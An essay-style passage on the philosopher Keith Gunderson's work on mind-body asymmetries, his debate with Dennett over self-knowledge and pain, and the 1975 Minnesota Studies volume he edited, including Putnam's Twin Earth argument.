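Programs now do much of what Gunderson counted as receptive. Shevlin (2025), in *Behaviourism's Revenge*, describes how AI systems went from narrow tools to capturing much of the complexity of human conversation within a decade. He adds that more and more users credit these systems with minds, some playfully and some in earnest. Whether any of the systems feels anything is still disputed. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, questions the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness, and argues for taking seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on being a living organism. If he is right, feeling is program-resistant for a reason Gunderson left open, and a conscious machine would have to be in some sense alive.

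## The mind-body paper of 1970 and the volume edited in 1975

As an identity theorist, Feigl had to explain how a patient and a doctor can know the same pain in such different ways. Gunderson, whose criticism Feigl had called "incisive and pertinent", took up this difference in "Asymmetries and Mind-Body Perplexities". The paper appeared in Radner and Winokur's *Analyses of Theories and Methods of Physics and Psychology* (1970), the fourth volume of Minnesota Studies.

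The asymmetry is between how people find out about their own minds and how they find out about everyone else's. A teacher learns that a pupil has a headache from what the pupil says, from the pupil's face or, in principle, from a brain scan. The teacher does none of this to find out about her own headache.

Gunderson's starting point in the paper, quoted in Carpenter's doctoral thesis *Neutral Monism Against the Qualiophiles* (2018), was that a physical account of the mind seemed to him quite convincing "so long as I consider anyone except myself". Even in his own case, he could accept a physical description of any one aspect of his mind, but he balked at describing every aspect that way at once. So his puzzle was less about raw feels than about a self that always seems to be left over after the description.

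### Eyes, sentences and speech

Gunderson explained the leftover self by comparing it with ordinary things that cannot observe themselves completely. An eye cannot see itself seeing. Someone who glances from one eye to the other in a mirror never sees the eyes move, though a friend standing alongside does. It would be silly to conclude from this that one's own eyes have a hidden property that other people's eyes lack.

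Sentences have a similar limit. A sentence cannot quote itself in full, because "no whole sentence can be one of its own constituents", but a different sentence can always quote it.

Gunderson's other comparison was with speech. If a colleague says that it is cold in here, her listeners have to work out whether she is complaining or wants somebody to shut the window. She does not have to interpret the remark, because she is the one making it. But she and her listeners are dealing with the same remark, and it contains nothing extra that is present only for her.

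Logicians draw a related distinction between using a word and mentioning it. "Boston is large" uses the name of the city, while "'Boston' has six letters" mentions it. People likewise use their minds whenever they investigate anything, and they cannot at the same moment study everything they are using. According to Carpenter, the philosopher of science William Wimsatt named Gunderson's paper as a major influence for its use of this distinction.

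### The argument about physicalism

Gunderson then applied the comparisons to the brain. He supposed that some processing centre in the brain cannot process information about its own processing. A neuroscientist could then study her own brain up to a certain point, which he called P, and no further. She could go past P in other people's brains, and they could go past it in hers. Carpenter's account of the paper supports the following reconstruction:

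1. A physical description of other people does not seem to leave anything out.
2. A physical description of oneself does seem to leave something out, namely whatever is doing the describing at the time.
3. Every investigator has this blind spot, whether or not the investigator is a purely physical thing.
4. People can study in others what they cannot study in themselves, and what they find past P is similar in kind to what they find before it.
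5. So the blind spot is no reason to think that one's own mind differs in kind from what one finds in other people.
6. So the blind spot is no evidence against physicalism.

Gunderson's claim about blind spots holds for people who try to investigate the whole of themselves while they are doing the investigating, and he doesn't need anything stronger. A running record of everything a machine is doing would have to cover the making of the record, then the recording of that, and so on. In one sense a thing can contain a complete description of itself, since programmers have written many programs that print out their own full code, but such a printout is a fixed text rather than a running record.

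He had to assume that what lies past P is similar in kind to the rest. If scientists studying other people's brains found something there that no physical theory could describe, the argument would not defend physicalism. It would only give each scientist reason to expect the same thing in their own brain.

Gunderson's argument removes one reason for doubting physicalism but gives no reason to believe it. He summed up his position as "I am identical in kind with what I find other people to be", which leaves open what other people are. He described this as metaphysically neutral.

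Carpenter doubts that it is, because Gunderson treats what outsiders can observe as a better guide to the truth than what the person experiences. That seems right. If two things are the same in kind, one can start from either. A physicalist starts from other people's brains and concludes that one's own mind is physical too. Someone else could start from their own experience and conclude that brains, and perhaps all matter, have an inner side, which leads towards panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of consciousness. Near the end of the paper, Gunderson wondered whether physicalism and panpsychism might be the same doctrine, but decided the question was too crazy and deep to consider there.

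### Do other people present no puzzle?

The weakest premise is that physical descriptions of other people seem complete. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. A bat navigates by echoes, and a scientist might know every physical fact about how its brain does this and still wonder what the echoes are like for the bat. The scientist is studying the bat from outside, where the blind spot does not apply. If the description still seems incomplete, the blind spot cannot fully explain the problem.

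A defender of Gunderson could reply that people wonder about bats only because they try to imagine being one, and so apply to bats a puzzle about themselves. This reply has some merit, since a surgeon looking at an X-ray of a stranger's broken leg is unlikely to be troubled by the mind-body problem, but more likely to be if the leg is her own.

But the reply does not explain why there is a feeling to imagine. A security camera cannot film the whole of itself either, and nobody thinks it has an inner life, so something other than a blind spot must account for the difference between the camera and the teacher with a headache. Carpenter makes the related objection that people seem to have experiences with particular qualities, not just the bare fact of experiencing something.

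The same difficulty affects what Gunderson wrote about the "grain" problem, which Sellars had made well known. A patch of pink looks smooth and continuous, but the brain consists of separate cells with gaps between them, so it is hard to see how the pink could be anything in the brain. Gunderson thought the problem rested on the mistaken assumption that a gapless point of view must be somewhere in the gappy brain, as if an observer could come across it there. He suggested that the closest one could get to seeing another person's point of view from outside would be a screen showing where the person was but not the person's body. This is a good reason not to search the brain for a smooth pink patch, but it does not explain why using those cells should make anything look smooth or pink.

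Gunderson returned to the subject in his 1989 essay on Leibniz's "walk-in machine", written for Maxwell's memorial volume. In 1714 Leibniz had imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill, and claimed that the visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing to explain a perception. The 1970 paper suggests an answer to Leibniz: the visitor is inspecting somebody else's mind and should not expect to experience it as its owner does.

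### Gophers in Minnesota

Gunderson's 1972 article in the *Journal of Philosophy*, "Content and Consciousness and the Mind-Body Problem", was his contribution to the symposium on Dennett's first book. Judging from Dennett's reply, which quotes the article, Gunderson thought that Dennett had treated the easy cases, such as recognising a face, as though they were the hard ones, and that his account left out the first-person side of the asymmetry. The systems Dennett described could be a he, a she or an it, but "never an I or a me to me".

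Gunderson's example was the sentence "I suppose that there are gophers in Minnesota". He held that the way he comes to know that he supposes this is radically different from the way he might come to know that Dennett does.

Dennett conceded that the big problem lay in the asymmetries Gunderson had described, and that it is a long way from crediting a system with beliefs to crediting a person with pain. He regarded beliefs and desires as the building blocks for an account of pain, and denied having mistaken them for the hard part. To explain why programmers do so well with them, he said that a belief has no feel of its own, though coming to believe something may bring relief or smugness. He suspected that this lack of feel is just what makes belief program-receptive.

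Dennett did not accept the conclusion Gunderson drew from his gopher example, because "suppose" can mean two things. If Gunderson is saying to himself at this moment that there are gophers in Minnesota, he has access to that thought which nobody else has. But "suppose" can also mean "believe", and then Gunderson is better placed than Dennett to know what he supposes only because he has seen more of his own behaviour. People deceive themselves about what they believe. A man may sincerely say that he trusts his brother and still count the money whenever his brother has been near it, and his wife may be the first to notice the distrust. Dennett was right about this, and the asymmetry between knowing one's own mind and knowing someone else's is less sharp for beliefs than Gunderson's example suggests.

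Dennett then proposed that people are infallible about what they mean to say. If Smith reports that he sees a man approaching, he may be wrong about the man, and even about which of his inner states is guiding his movements. But if his words do not match what he meant to say, he has made a slip of the tongue and has not reported anything, so his genuine reports always match. Dennett admitted that he had secured this infallibility by a "cheap trick" of definition. He nonetheless claimed that a system would have an inner life if it had this kind of authority over its own reports, and would lack one otherwise, however sophisticated its behaviour.

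Dennett's account is hard to accept for pain. A dog with a thorn in its paw does not mean to say anything, so it seems to have no inner life on this account, and the thorn does not hurt it. Dennett wrote that the pain in his toe was surely not just a matter of his meaning to tell somebody about it. He concluded that nothing could have all the features people expect of a pain, because they expect to have perfect access to it and also expect it to control what they do. He preferred to give up pains, as people ordinarily conceive them, rather than his theory. Gunderson's complaint is stronger here than it was for gophers, since a theory that explains pain by denying that anything fits the description still leaves out the "I".

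### Editing *Language, Mind, and Knowledge*

Gunderson's other large contribution to Minnesota Studies was editing its seventh volume, *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* (1975). The book came only partly out of the conference he had directed. According to the publisher's description, other contributors wrote their papers independently, so the collection was looser than the Center's usual method of workshop and revision would have produced.

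The contributors included several of the best-known philosophers of the period and the linguist Noam Chomsky. David Lewis asked how a language, defined mathematically as a function that pairs strings of sounds or marks with meanings, is related to the social practice of talking. He answered that a population uses a language when its members keep up a convention of being truthful in it and trusting one another to be truthful. John Searle sorted the things people do with words into five classes: statements, requests, promises, expressions of feeling such as thanks, and declarations such as "I resign". Chomsky (1975), in *Knowledge of Language*, wrote about what speakers know when they know a language. He had long held that they follow a system of rules most of which they cannot state, which poses a problem for the view that people know their own minds best.

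Dennett's chapter was close to Gunderson's interests. Dennett asked whether brain scientists might one day crack a "cerebral code" and read off what a person believes. He read the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe as denying this on the ground that only people's past and future actions and experiences bear on what they believe or intend. He thought this view was often plausible, and gave the example of Jack Ruby, Lee Harvey Oswald's killer, claiming in court that he did not know the gun was loaded.

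Gunderson edited this one book, while Maxwell and the retired Feigl edited its series. The Minnesota Center for Philosophy of Science's list of the series shows that individual volumes usually had different editors. Roger Stuewer edited the fifth, and Maxwell and Robert Anderson edited the sixth in the same year as Gunderson's. *Language, Mind, and Knowledge* is the only edited book in Philosophie.ch's bibliography of Gunderson.

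### "The Meaning of 'Meaning'"

Hilary Putnam's long chapter, "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", became the most famous in the book. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, also called "water", has a different chemical formula, which he shortened to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew this chemistry, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and images when they used the word. Yet the man on Earth was talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and his double about XYZ. Putnam concluded that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and partly on other speakers. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because experts could tell them apart.

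The chapter is famous partly because its example is quick to explain and surprisingly hard to answer. It also contradicted what many philosophers had assumed without argument, that grasping a word's meaning is a state of mind that determines what the word applies to. Tyler Burge and others soon extended the conclusion from words to thoughts, so philosophers of mind could not ignore a paper about language.

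Two robots running the same program, one on each planet, would also refer to different liquids when they asked for water. A program alone therefore does not determine what a machine's words refer to, although the reason has nothing to do with how anything feels.

Putnam's example also complicates what Gunderson had written about speech in 1970. As Gunderson held, the man on Earth does not have to interpret his own word "water". But he does not know what makes the word refer to H<sub>2</sub>O, and a chemist from a later century could tell him more about what he was referring to than he could work out for himself.
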